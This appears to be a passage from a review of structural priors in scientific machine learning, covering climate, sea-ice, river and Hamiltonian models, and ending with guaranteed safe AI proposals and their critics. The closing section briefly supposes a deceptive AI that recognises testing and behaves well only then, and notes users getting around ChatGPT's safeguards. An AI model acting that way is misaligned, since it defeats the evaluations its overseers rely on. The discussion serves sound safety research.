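When the ocean was warmed by 4 °C, the air warmed by 3.0 °C in NeuralGCM and 4.2 °C in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker warming to NeuralGCM's lack of land feedbacks. That may be only part of the reason, because NeuralGCM warmed 8% less than the physics-based models at +2 °C and 29% less at +4 °C, and a missing feedback would not obviously make the gap grow so fast. In separate one-year runs at +4 °C, the air warmed by 0.89 °C per degree of ocean warming, compared with 0.75 °C in the longer runs. A slow drift back towards the training climate would fit these figures, although the one-year runs also used a different pattern of sea temperatures.

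NeuralGCM reproduced several features that it could not have copied from its training years, including the extra warming high above the tropics and stronger jet streams, but it failed to reproduce others. In the physics-based models, the southern jet stream moved 0.38 degrees of latitude towards the pole per degree of warming, while in NeuralGCM it moved 0.64 degrees towards the equator. The tropical circulation also did not weaken as it did in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues think this reflects the learned treatment of convection.

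The most instructive failure was in the lower stratosphere above the tropics, where NeuralGCM produced strong cooling that the physics-based models did not. Observations show that the lower atmosphere has warmed while the lower stratosphere has cooled, mainly because carbon dioxide rose and ozone declined. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input. Chen and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate warming below with cooling above, and applied this association to an experiment in which only the ocean had changed.

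Most of the false cooling came from air rising too fast, since rising air expands and cools. Correct equations of motion did not prevent this, because the solver can calculate the cooling accurately from a wrong circulation. Training also constrained the stratosphere weakly, at only four levels.

The comparison supports the limited claim that the hybrid's global averages and many large-scale patterns remain plausible well outside its training data. Chen and colleagues credit the combination of solver and network, and cite Zhang and Merlis, who emphasise the solver's role in constraining the response to warming. But the warming test included no fully learned model, so it doesn't measure how much the solver contributed.

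### Climate-invariant inputs and unstable hybrids

A structural prior can also be built into a network's input variables. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so with 4 °C of warming, air at the same relative humidity contains about 31% more vapour. If the network's input is the amount of vapour, some values will fall outside its training range, whereas relative humidity will mostly stay within it.

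Beucler and colleagues developed this idea in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2024), using physical knowledge to rescale a network's inputs so that their distribution changes little between climates. This turns part of the extrapolation into interpolation. The rescaling resembles giving the sliding-box network v² instead of v, and it has a similar risk, because it helps only if clouds respond to the new variable in much the same way in both climates.

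Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, tested the humidity version on an imaginary planet covered by ocean. In their original climate model, each grid cell contains a small simulation of clouds that takes a lot of computing. They trained networks on data from one climate to replace those simulations, then connected them to the large-scale solver in a climate with an ocean surface 4 °C warmer. Because results vary widely between networks, they trained 330 for each set of inputs. The table gives the share of runs that completed one simulated year.

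| Network inputs for moisture and other conditions | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Amount of water vapour | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, plus north–south wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity, plus heating and moistening in the previous step | 14% |

Using relative humidity nearly tripled the share of runs that finished, but 87% still failed. The network's output changes the atmosphere it receives as its next input, so a small error can push the model even further from the training data. Lin and colleagues don't give these shares for the original climate, so it's unclear from the table how many of the failures the warming caused.

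Accuracy on stored data was a poor guide to which inputs would work best. On stored examples from the warmer climate, the networks given wind, ozone and the sun's angle had larger errors than those given relative humidity alone, but they completed more runs once connected to the solver. The networks given the amount of vapour were no more accurate on those examples than a linear regression.

These networks still received raw temperatures, which differed from the training data in the warmer climate, and Lin and colleagues suggest transforming those too. For now, they conclude that the better inputs do not remove the need to train on simulations of several climates. Training on several climates widens the training range, much as expert augmentation did for the pendulum.

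### Conserving the mass of sea ice

Lin and colleagues could not enforce conservation laws in their networks without adding further inputs and outputs. Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues (2026), in *FloeNet*, chose their network's outputs to make conservation possible. FloeNet imitates a physics-based model of sea ice in six-hour steps. It predicts how much ice grows, melts and drifts in or out of each grid cell, then updates the mass:

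new mass = old mass + growth − melt + net inflow

The update guarantees that every change in mass has a recorded cause, but the network can still predict the wrong amount of growth or melting.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same type to predict the new mass directly. Both networks learned from simulated ice for 1969 to 2005, driven by reconstructed weather. The researchers then ran them with weather and ocean conditions from the recent past, a pre-industrial climate and a climate in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. The table gives the average error in Arctic ice volume, in cubic kilometres.

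| Climate | FloeNet | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Recent (2006–2022) | +40 | +1,175 |
| Pre-industrial | +2,645 | +3,470 |
| Rising carbon dioxide | +1,389 | +2,616 |

FloeNet had lower error than the other network in all three climates, but its robustness gap was not consistently smaller. In the pre-industrial climate, FloeNet's error grew by 2,605 km³, compared with 2,295 km³ for the other network. With rising carbon dioxide, it grew by 1,349 km³, compared with 1,441 km³. Most of FloeNet's advantage was already present in familiar conditions.

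In the pre-industrial climate, the direct network put too much ice north of Greenland and too little on the Pacific side of the Arctic. These partly cancelled out in the total volume, which therefore understates the network's errors. FloeNet also reproduced the year-to-year changes in volume more accurately.

FloeNet's ice was too thick in both the colder and the warmer climate. If it had drifted towards its training climate as AIFS did, its ice would have been too thin in the colder climate and too thick only in the warmer one. Gregory and colleagues suggest that the missing conservation of *energy* may be responsible, since nothing stops the network from freezing more water than the loss of heat allows. They plan to add that constraint.

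Mass conservation may not account for the whole improvement. FloeNet predicts rates of growth, melting and transport, while the other network predicts concentrations, masses and ice velocities. Predicting changes may be easier than predicting whole states even without the constraint, and the fast-changing velocities may have added noise to the other network's ice thickness. The task also suits the constraint unusually well because the training data come from a simulation that conserves mass almost exactly, whereas the Alpine precipitation records were biased.

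### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

Tests in simulated future climates require a lot of computation, and each covers only one possible future. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a test that requires less computation, in which a model is trained on one season and tested on another. The laws of physics are the same in January and July, so only the inputs change. Climate scientists already use seasons in a related way. For example, they measure how much sunlight the ground absorbs as snow retreats each spring to narrow their estimates of how strongly snow loss will amplify long-term warming.

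To test whether a shift between seasons can stand in for a shift between decades, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues built 200 small networks that predict monthly precipitation from temperature, moisture and the height of a pressure level. They trained each design twice, once on one season with the opposite season as the test, and once on 1979–1988 with 2019–2025 as the test. In three of four regions, the designs that did better across seasons also tended to do better across decades. In the fourth, the change in climate was too weak to separate good designs from bad ones.

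This supports using seasons to rank similar networks, but it doesn't show that a network's error in summer predicts the size of its error in 2050. Carbon dioxide concentration also barely changes between winter and summer, so a seasonal test can't show how a model would respond to a large increase.

The main experiment used ClimSim, a public dataset from a ten-year climate simulation. As in Lin and colleagues' study, the networks replace small cloud simulations inside a larger model. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues took seven designs, including the five best entries in a public competition, and trained each separately on every season in each of four regions, with three random starts. This produced 336 trained models, which they evaluated in 1,008 tests on unfamiliar seasons.

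Comparing a network's winter error with its summer error would be misleading, because some seasons are harder to predict for any model. The researchers therefore compare each network with one of the same design that trained on the test season:

relative error = L(trained on season i, tested on season j) / L(trained on season j, tested on season j)

L is the average absolute error. Suppose a network trained on winter has an error of 3 in winter and 6 in summer, while one trained on summer has an error of 5 in summer. The first network's error doubles in summer, but its relative error is only 6/5 = 1.2, so most of the increase comes from summer being harder to predict. The robustness gap combines this difficulty with the effect of training on a different season.

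They measure the size of each shift by the energy distance between the two seasons:

distance = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are random atmospheric states from one season, Y and Y′ are random states from the other, and E denotes an average. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Relative error rose with distance for all seven designs, in every region and for every group of outputs. The correlation between distance and the logarithm of relative error ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across designs, so distance accounts for less than a third of the variation. The networks already received moisture as relative humidity, a climate-invariant input, but this wasn't enough to prevent the degradation.

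Some of the remaining variation comes from the distance measure, which counts every input whether or not it matters for the output. Spring is further from winter than autumn is over all the inputs, but closer in the temperature and humidity that determine how much heat the sky radiates downwards. Networks trained on winter predicted that heat better in spring than in autumn. In a few cases the relative error fell below 1. Networks trained on autumn predicted summer changes in cloud water better than networks trained on summer did, because autumn includes nearly the whole range of summer values and more extremes.

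### Dividing a radiation model by physical regime

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then asked whether physical structure reduces this degradation. The task was to predict two quantities at the ground, the sunlight absorbed and the heat radiated down from the sky. Their physical model calculates the sunlight as

absorbed sunlight = S · μ^γ · T · (1 − α)

where S is the incoming sunlight, μ is the cosine of the sun's angle from the vertical, γ is a fitted exponent, T is the share that gets through the atmosphere and α is the share reflected. The model has one version of this formula for clear skies and another for cloudy skies, and it blends them according to the estimated cloudiness. It treats the downward heat similarly, using the law that radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature. In total it has 38 adjustable parameters.

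The researchers compared it with two ordinary networks of about 8 million parameters each and with a network divided into separate parts for clear and cloudy skies and for sunlight and heat. Each part receives only the inputs relevant to its task, and the network blends their outputs using the physical model's estimate of cloudiness. The divided network keeps the physical model's structure but learns the relations that the formulas would otherwise fix.

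The physical model had the lowest relative error in unfamiliar seasons but was the least accurate in its training season. The ordinary networks were accurate in their training season but degraded most in unfamiliar ones. The divided network fell between them. It degraded less than the ordinary networks and was much more accurate than the physical model. This pattern held for all four training seasons.

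However, the simpler of the two ordinary networks remained more accurate than the more robust models in every test season, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Its error increased more under the shift, but from a much lower starting point, so its OOD error was still lower. The LSTM likewise degraded more than the hybrid when the Alps warmed but remained more accurate. Among these models, the simpler ordinary network is the best choice for forecasting the seasons tested. The case for the more robust models depends on larger shifts, which might eliminate its lead.

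Relative error also makes a rigid model look better than it is. With only 38 parameters, the versions trained on summer and winter can't differ much, so their errors on any one season will be similar and the ratio will be close to 1, even if both are poor. The physical model's low accuracy is weak evidence about process-based models in general, because the model receives temperature, humidity and cloud water only near the ground, while the radiation schemes in full climate models use the whole column of air.

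The divided network differs from the ordinary ones in size and training as well as structure. It has about 2 million parameters, a quarter as many as the simpler ordinary network, and was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units to discourage overfitting. Either difference could make it more robust, even without the physical insight behind its structure.

All these scores come from stored data. The researchers did not run any of the networks inside a climate model, where each prediction would affect the next input. Lin and colleagues found that sets of inputs that gave larger errors on stored data could produce more stable simulations, so the ranking of the radiation models might also change inside a climate model.

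## Ablation tests of whether the prior causes the gain

The radiation network divided by physical regime held up better in unfamiliar seasons than ordinary networks did, but its structure may not be the reason. The same doubt applies to most hybrids. A hybrid may beat a plain network because of another design choice or because the plain network was badly tuned. It may beat the equations alone because its network learned to bypass them, as one did in the pushing experiment by outputting false contact points. Ablations, which remove or damage one component to see what it contributed, can help separate these explanations.

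On US catchments, the hybrid HBV river model's median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) comes within 0.02 of the LSTM's, but the hybrid averages 16 copies of HBV, and Xia attributes most of its gain to the averaging. Xia cites results from Poudel and Steinschneider in which 16 copies with parameters fixed over time score 0.71 and a single copy scores 0.63. Letting the network change the parameters daily added only 0.018 in the original hybrid. Comparing that hybrid with a single ordinary HBV would therefore overstate the benefit of the daily network, because most of the gain came from using more copies.

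### River models with deliberately damaged equations

If the equations in a hybrid matter, replacing them with bad ones should make it less accurate. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested this on 669 British catchments in *To bucket or not to bucket?*. Their hybrid uses an LSTM to set every parameter of the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), a close relative of HBV, each day. They then replaced SHM with two deliberately poor versions. One has a single bucket and leaves out most of SHM's processes. The other, called NonSense, sends rain first into the slow groundwater store, then into a faster store, and finally into the soil, which drains into the river.

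The table gives the median NSE and, for the hybrids, the median correlation between the water in the soil store and an independent estimate of soil moisture.

| Equations | NSE, equations alone | NSE with the LSTM | Soil moisture correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM only) | – | 0.87 | – |

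On their own, the damaged equations were far worse than SHM. When the LSTM set their parameters, the single bucket outperformed SHM, and NonSense came within 0.04 of it. The results were similar on 60 catchments with little human influence, so dams and water transfers don't explain them.

The bucket's equation shows how this is possible:

outflow = S / k

S is the water in the bucket, and the network can set k to any value between 1 and 500 each day. With 100 mm in the bucket, it can release anything from 0.2 mm to 100 mm. The equation prevents the model from releasing more water than the bucket holds, but barely restricts when it releases that water.

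The damage in NonSense did lower the NSE, from 0.84 to 0.80, which means roughly a quarter more squared error. Some of the extra error may come from the parameter limits, because training pushed the storage times of the first two stores down to their minimum. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues think wider limits might have raised the score.

Researchers often defend hybrids by checking their predictions of a quantity they were not trained on, such as soil moisture. This check is weak evidence here, because even NonSense passes it (last column of the table). Soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. Lees and colleagues had earlier trained a small extra model to estimate soil moisture from the internal state of a plain LSTM. Its estimates reached a correlation of 0.90, though unlike the hybrids it needed soil moisture data for training.

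Both damaged versions still conserve water, so the experiment can't show whether that law helps. Some evidence suggests that it hurts where the data are poor. The SHM hybrid scored below zero, which is worse than predicting the average flow every day, in 44 catchments, compared with only 3 for the LSTM. SHM alone also did worst in 37 of those 44, which suggests faulty rainfall or evaporation records. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* reports a more direct test, in which enforcing the water balance in machine-learning models appeared to reduce overall skill. The average loss of skill is probably small, because a mass-conserving LSTM cited by Xia came within 0.02 of the ordinary one.

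Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained on hundreds of catchments in 1980–1997 and tested on the same catchments in 1998–2008. Their results therefore show that the equations add little when data are plentiful and conditions are familiar. A prior should help most when data are scarce, so a test with 20 catchments might separate SHM from NonSense more clearly. A test on extreme floods might also do so, because Acuña Espinoza and colleagues later found a slight advantage for hybrids there. Running a damaged hybrid on the same floods would show whether the equations cause that advantage.

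### Entropy as a measure of the network's compensation

With perfect equations, the right parameters would be constant and the network would have no reason to change them. In practice it often changes them a great deal. In one British catchment the parameters jumped from day to day, and the score rose from 0.73 with SHM alone to 0.90 with the hybrid. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turn this observation into a measurement. They use entropy, which is larger when a quantity spreads over a wider range of values:

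H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p is the probability density of x. If x is spread evenly over a range of width w, its entropy is log w, which is 0 for a width of 1 and −2.3 for a width of 0.1. A lower value means less variation.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measure the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the list of numbers from which it computes the parameters. They don't use the entropy of the parameters themselves because models differ in how many they have, and adding a useless parameter that hardly varies lowers the total. They give every network the same number of hidden states and use a plain LSTM, which predicts the flow directly, as the reference. They infer that the equations made the network's task easier if a hybrid's entropy is lower than the plain LSTM's, and that the network had to compensate for the equations if it is higher.

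The first test used an invented river with a single store, whose outflow is S^1.2/24. Real British rainfall was fed into this equation to generate the flow, and hybrids were then trained with correct and incorrect equations.

| Equations in the hybrid | What the network did | Entropy relative to the plain LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| The true equation | Kept the parameters almost constant, at their true values | Lower |
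| The true equation plus an unnecessary threshold | Set the threshold to zero and found the true values | Lower |
| One store with outflow S/k and an overflow | Raised k at low flow and reduced it at high flow | Higher |
| Two stores with outflow S/k, in series | Varied both values of k in the same way | Higher |

A short calculation explains the third row. For S/k to equal S^1.2/24, k must be 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 with 10 mm in the store and 9.6 with 100 mm. The network can produce these values, so all the hybrids fitted the flow almost perfectly. Entropy could distinguish the right equation from the wrong ones when accuracy alone could not.

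Álvarez Chaves and colleagues then applied the measure to the plain LSTM and to the SHM, single-bucket and NonSense hybrids on 671 British catchments. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments, and the SHM hybrid had the lowest in only 8 catchments. Median entropy was −151 for the plain LSTM, −128 for the NonSense hybrid, −113 for the SHM hybrid and −111 for the single-bucket hybrid. The researchers conclude that the constraints generally made prediction harder and that the hybrids did well because their LSTM component compensated. The accuracy scores are consistent with this, since no hybrid had a higher median NSE than the plain LSTM.

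NonSense had the lowest entropy of the three hybrids, apparently because the network could easily make it behave like a different model. In one catchment, the network kept the level of the groundwater store almost constant, so the store no longer affected the pattern of flow. It also made the soil's capacity follow its water content from day today, so new water overflowed at once. The three stores in series then behaved much like a single store with a delay. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that a network has followed the equations as intended, so researchers also have to inspect the parameters. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, a conference summary of this work, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) describe such overwriting as silent because it doesn't show up in the predicted flow.

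The ranking across Britain is less secure than the one for the invented river, where the true equation is known. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues designed the measure for models of equal accuracy, and they acknowledge that these models weren't equally accurate. Entropy also depends on the scale of the hidden states. If each of the 64 states moved over half the range and the weights applied to them were doubled, the predictions could stay nearly the same, but the entropy would fall by 64 × log 2, or about 44. That is more than the difference between the LSTM and any of the hybrids, though networks of the same design may not differ that much in scale.

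These experiments also test a very loose hybrid, in which all eight of SHM's parameters can change every day. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let the network vary only one parameter, the hybrid was just slightly more accurate than SHM alone, and its entropy was higher than with all eight. The network could no longer compensate for most of the faults in the equations. The Alpine hybrid allowed daily changes in two parameters of each HBV copy, so its equations probably constrained it more than SHM constrained the British hybrid.

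### What makes Hamiltonian neural networks accurate

An ablation can also show that a prior helps for a different reason than its designers supposed. Hamiltonian neural networks, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, predict motion by learning a single function, the energy H of a system with position q and momentum p. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

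For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, H is p²/(2m) + kq²/2. The equations give dq/dt = p/m, the velocity, and dp/dt = −kq, the spring's force.

Hamiltonian neural networks predict many simulated systems much better than a neural ODE, a network that learns the system's rates of change directly. The usual explanation was that Hamiltonian networks conserve energy. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) separated four properties of these networks and tested them on simulated chains of pendulums and springs. The predictions ran 20 times longer than the training examples.

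A Hamiltonian network guarantees only that its learned energy function, H, stays constant along every path. Training compares observed motion with predicted motion, which depends on the slopes of H and not on its value. A slope error of 0.01 that persists over a distance of 100 changes the value of H by 1, so H can differ greatly from the real energy even when the predicted motion is good. In the tests, the real energy drifted in both Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs. Among networks with equal prediction errors, the Hamiltonian ones conserved it no better.

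Symplectic motion preserves the area of any patch of starting states on a plot of position against momentum, though the patch may stretch and bend. Friction breaks this rule because a damped pendulum always comes to rest, so the patch shrinks to a point. For the systems in question, motion is symplectic exactly when some energy function generates it through Hamilton's equations. Gruver and colleagues could therefore give a neural ODE the Hamiltonian structure by penalising violations of symplecticity. This brought no real benefit at any penalty weight. A penalty is a weaker test than an exact constraint, but there was no consistent improvement even when the remaining violations were very small.

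In a system with second-order structure, velocity is the rate of change of position, and forces directly change only the velocity. Many Hamiltonian networks have this structure because their designers split the Hamiltonian into kinetic and potential energy. Gruver and colleagues built it into a neural ODE by fixing dq/dt = v, so the network had to learn only the acceleration. This closed most of the gap between the neural ODE and Hamiltonian networks, although the resulting network was neither symplectic nor energy-conserving. Hamiltonian networks without second-order structure did significantly worse than those with it.

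The remaining advantage depended on the coordinates. For a double pendulum described by joint angles, the formulas for the accelerations have many more terms than the formula for the energy, so the energy is easier to learn. For springs in ordinary x and y coordinates, the formulas are about equally complicated, and the neural ODE performed as well or slightly better.

These findings matter most for systems that gain or lose energy. On simulated walking and hopping robots, which have motors and touch the ground, the Hamiltonian networks had trouble fitting even the training data and did worse than plain neural ODEs. Neural ODEs with second-order structure did best on the robots, but the plain neural ODE beat both alternatives on a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor.

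Second-order structure is itself a structural prior, so a prior did cause most of the gain. But it is much more general than energy conservation, and it holds even when there is friction. Conservation can still help, as it often did in the molecular simulations described earlier. Those simulations run for far more steps, so small energy errors have time to accumulate.

### Weak baselines and unreported failures

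Ablations compare versions of one model, but a claim that a model beats the alternatives also depends on how good those alternatives are. For *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a neural network for solving the equations of fluid flow with that of a standard numerical solver. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the network was faster. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline and 14 used a strong one, and they were uncertain about the other 2.

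A baseline could be weak for two reasons. Some papers compared a fast but less accurate network with a slow, highly accurate solver, although a solver also runs faster on a coarser grid. Others used a solver that was inefficient for the problem. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the solver outperformed the network in seven. In one highly cited case, the network had been 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64 by 64 grid, but it was only 7 times faster than a better solver on a 7 by 7 grid. In another, the network had been 24 times faster than the original baseline but was 10 times slower than the stronger one.

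McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. In a random sample of papers, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. They also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers at this task. Only 5 of those abstracts reported the relative speed, compared with 61 of the 76 abstracts from papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting but not proof.

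Their audit covers speed claims in one field, so the 79% can't be applied to claims about data savings. But the incentives are similar, and a weak baseline can badly distort a data-saving factor. Suppose the baseline network's error falls as n^(−1/2) and poor tuning doubles it. The baseline then needs four times as much data to reach a given error, and a true factor of 2.5 is reported as 10. If the error falls as n^(−1/4), poor tuning raises the requirement sixteenfold. A reported factor of 10 would then correspond to a true factor of about 0.6, so the prior would *increase* the data needed.

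Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements in speed. If the same holds for data savings, the largest claims, such as NequIP's thousandfold figure, deserve the most caution. Selective reporting would also help explain the consistently good results in the review by Braun and colleagues. Weak baselines can also bias results against priors. When researchers propose a purely learned model, the equations are the baseline, and Xia's improved bucket model suggests that hydrologists had been comparing LSTMs with unnecessarily weak equations.

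### Controls for a convincing study

The most direct control is a model whose prior has been deliberately damaged. Researchers change only the equations and keep the network, the training procedure and the freedom to adjust parameters the same. The damage has to affect the knowledge that is supposed to cause the gain. To test whether water conservation causes it, for example, they need a version of the model that can create or lose water. They should also repeat the comparison with training sets of several sizes, because a test on a large dataset can't show whether the prior helps on a small one. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues note that the value of hybrid models on small datasets is still an open question.

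For a fair comparison, the data-driven baseline needs the same inputs, the same amount of tuning and the same number of averaged copies as the hybrid. Checking the baseline against published results also helps. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues did this before testing any hybrid, and their single LSTM reached a median NSE of 0.87 in Britain, compared with 0.88 for an earlier benchmark that averaged several LSTMs.

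Data augmentation gives the plain network the same knowledge through its training examples, as in the collision experiments. When the prior is an equation rather than a symmetry, researchers can pre-train the plain network on simulated data. If either method makes the plain network perform as well as the one with the built-in prior, the knowledge was useful but didn't have to be part of the model's structure.

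Using equal compute to train the models with and without the prior prevents the effect of extra compute from being mistaken for a benefit of the prior. The total should include the compute used for tuning runs and for generating any simulated data. A careful study reports both operation counts and actual training times.

Finally, researchers should choose the distribution shift and how to score it before they see any results. Suppose a hybrid and a network are equally likely to win any comparison, and researchers compare them under five shifts with two scores each. If the ten outcomes are independent, the hybrid will win at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The Alpine comparison of robustness gaps and OOD errors showed that the choice of score matters as much as the choice of shift. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish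 the study before anyone runs the experiment. This also lets researchers publish the result if the prior doesn't help.

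## What the results mean for AI safety proposals built on explicit models

Some AI safety researchers want to control powerful AI systems with the help of explicit models of the world that people can read and check. Their proposals rest on four premises:

- People can write such a model, or at least inspect one that a machine has written.
- The learned parts of the system respect the model.
- The model stays valid in new conditions.
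- Someone can put a bound on its errors.

The experiments on boxes, rivers and the atmosphere bear on all four, although nothing in those experiments was trying to defeat the model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks an output against both and produces either a proof that it is acceptable or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI can remain a black box because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

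Suppose an AI chooses how fast to push a box along a table that ends one metre away. The world model is the sliding formula, with a friction coefficient μ between 0.25 and 0.35, and the specification is that the box must stay on the table. In the worst case, μ is 0.25 and a box that starts at v m/s slides v²/4.9 metres. The verifier can therefore approve any starting speed up to 2.2 m/s without test pushes.

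Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column of the table adds the systems discussed so far that are closest to each kind.

| Level | World model | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | TD3, the controller that learns by trial and error |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | GraphCast |
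| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | – |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | CaRT+, roughly |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | – |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | – |

Hybrids don't fit a single level of this scale. In the hybrid HBV river model, the equations are readable enough for level 3, but the network that sets their parameters is as opaque as a level 1 model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such mixtures, such as a rigorous model of a machine's sensors alongside a weaker model of the people around it.

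They grade specifications and verifiers too. The highest level of specification encodes everything humans might want in every context. The verifier levels range from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees start at level 8 of 10, where the verifier can at least calculate what share of possible situations it has not checked.

### Testing, proof and the accuracy of the model

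David "davidad" Dalrymple argues that testing a property in some situations can't rule out its failure in others, and that only an argument covering every situation can. This is consistent with the theory of distribution shift, under which data from pushes at up to 1.5 m/s can't determine what happens at 3 m/s. Dalrymple and colleagues add practical examples. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. A deceptive AI could also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

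A proof avoids these problems because it covers every push speed, including speeds nobody has tried. But its guarantee holds only while the model matches the real table. If someone wets the table and μ falls to 0.1, an approved push at 2.2 m/s would carry the box 2.5 metres, well past the edge.

Dalrymple and colleagues address this by including the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

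(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this probability is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. If engineers estimate ε by testing the model, they need about 300,000 independent tests without an error to be 95% confident that ε is that small, and the result holds only under the conditions tested. Davidad's objection to testing an AI on samples therefore applies equally to testing its world model that way.

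So confidence in the model has to come partly from something other than tests. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, davidad attributes it to the brevity of good scientific theories, because short theories have kept working for hundreds of years in situations nobody had tried before. He also expects no surprises from new physics in power grids or factories, because physicists have explored scales of length and energy far beyond any that affect them.

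This is a good argument for the sliding formula and for structural priors in general, but the river experiments show a gap in it. Models that enforced conservation of water made errors where gauges missed snow or where rain drained into porous rock. The law is as secure as any, but the hydrologists' account of what entered and left the catchment was wrong. A world model of a power grid or a hospital would need thousands of such accounts.

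### Who would write the model, and who would check it

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other settings they know well or can control. For more complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is human-readable code that represents uncertainty explicitly.

In Xia's work on rivers, the readable equations of CaRT+ roughly matched a single LSTM on rivers with flow records, which suggests that some of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and readability came from poor equations. But Xia could check each change against decades of daily measurements, and few of the situations that worry safety researchers have such records.

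Davidad has a far larger effort in mind, in which thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists use AI to help audit the specifications that make up our scientific understanding of the Earth. The result would be a tool for answering questions such as whether one can prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, rather than a simulator. A neural network could help with the reasoning, as long as the proof includes a limit on the network's error.

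For some problems, it is realistic to check a network's answer, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If a network proposes a function f as the solution of the sliding equation v·f′(v) − 2f(v) = 0, anyone can substitute f and see how far the left side is from zero. This check bounds the error relative to the equation, but it doesn't show whether the equation describes sliding on the table.

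People reading a model also catch some errors much more easily than others. A hydrologist who read the equations of the NonSense river model would see at once that rain enters the groundwater before the soil. A hydrologist who checked only the predicted soil moisture would probably have approved the model, because those predictions looked realistic. An effect that nobody thought to include, such as a layer of porous rock, is even harder to notice because it doesn't appear in the equations.

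### Where learned parts come back in

In the hybrids, training often distorted the hand-specified part to fit the data. Guaranteed safe AI is less vulnerable to this because its world model is separate from the AI, so training the AI cannot alter it. But the world model may still rely on a learned component to estimate the current state of the world, and errors in that estimate can make a correct law produce wrong answers, as happened in Wehenkel and colleagues' pendulum hybrid.

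The specification can have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one level of specification that is written in logic but uses neural networks to link words such as "person" to physical states. If the network doesn't recognise someone in an unusual costume as a person, a proof that the robot never hits a person remains formally valid but doesn't protect them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole system where possible. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and an obstacle without formally defining what it means to classify every object correctly, though the car still has to detect the obstacle.

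### Critics of guaranteed safe AI and the proponents' replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says that even small language models, with a few billion parameters, are far too big for verification tools. That limit matters less for guaranteed safe AI, which checks the AI's outputs rather than its parameters. His main objection is that a world model only shifts the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort listing specific dangers and asking directly whether each could occur.

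His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of human DNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues list a more modest goal among the easier near-term tasks, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That requires a list of sequences and a secure machine, but no model of the human body. But they also include far more ambitious examples, such as a medical system whose world model describes human physiology and a "climate agent" that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. Climate models are among the most thoroughly developed of any open system, yet nobody has observations of a much warmer world to check them against.

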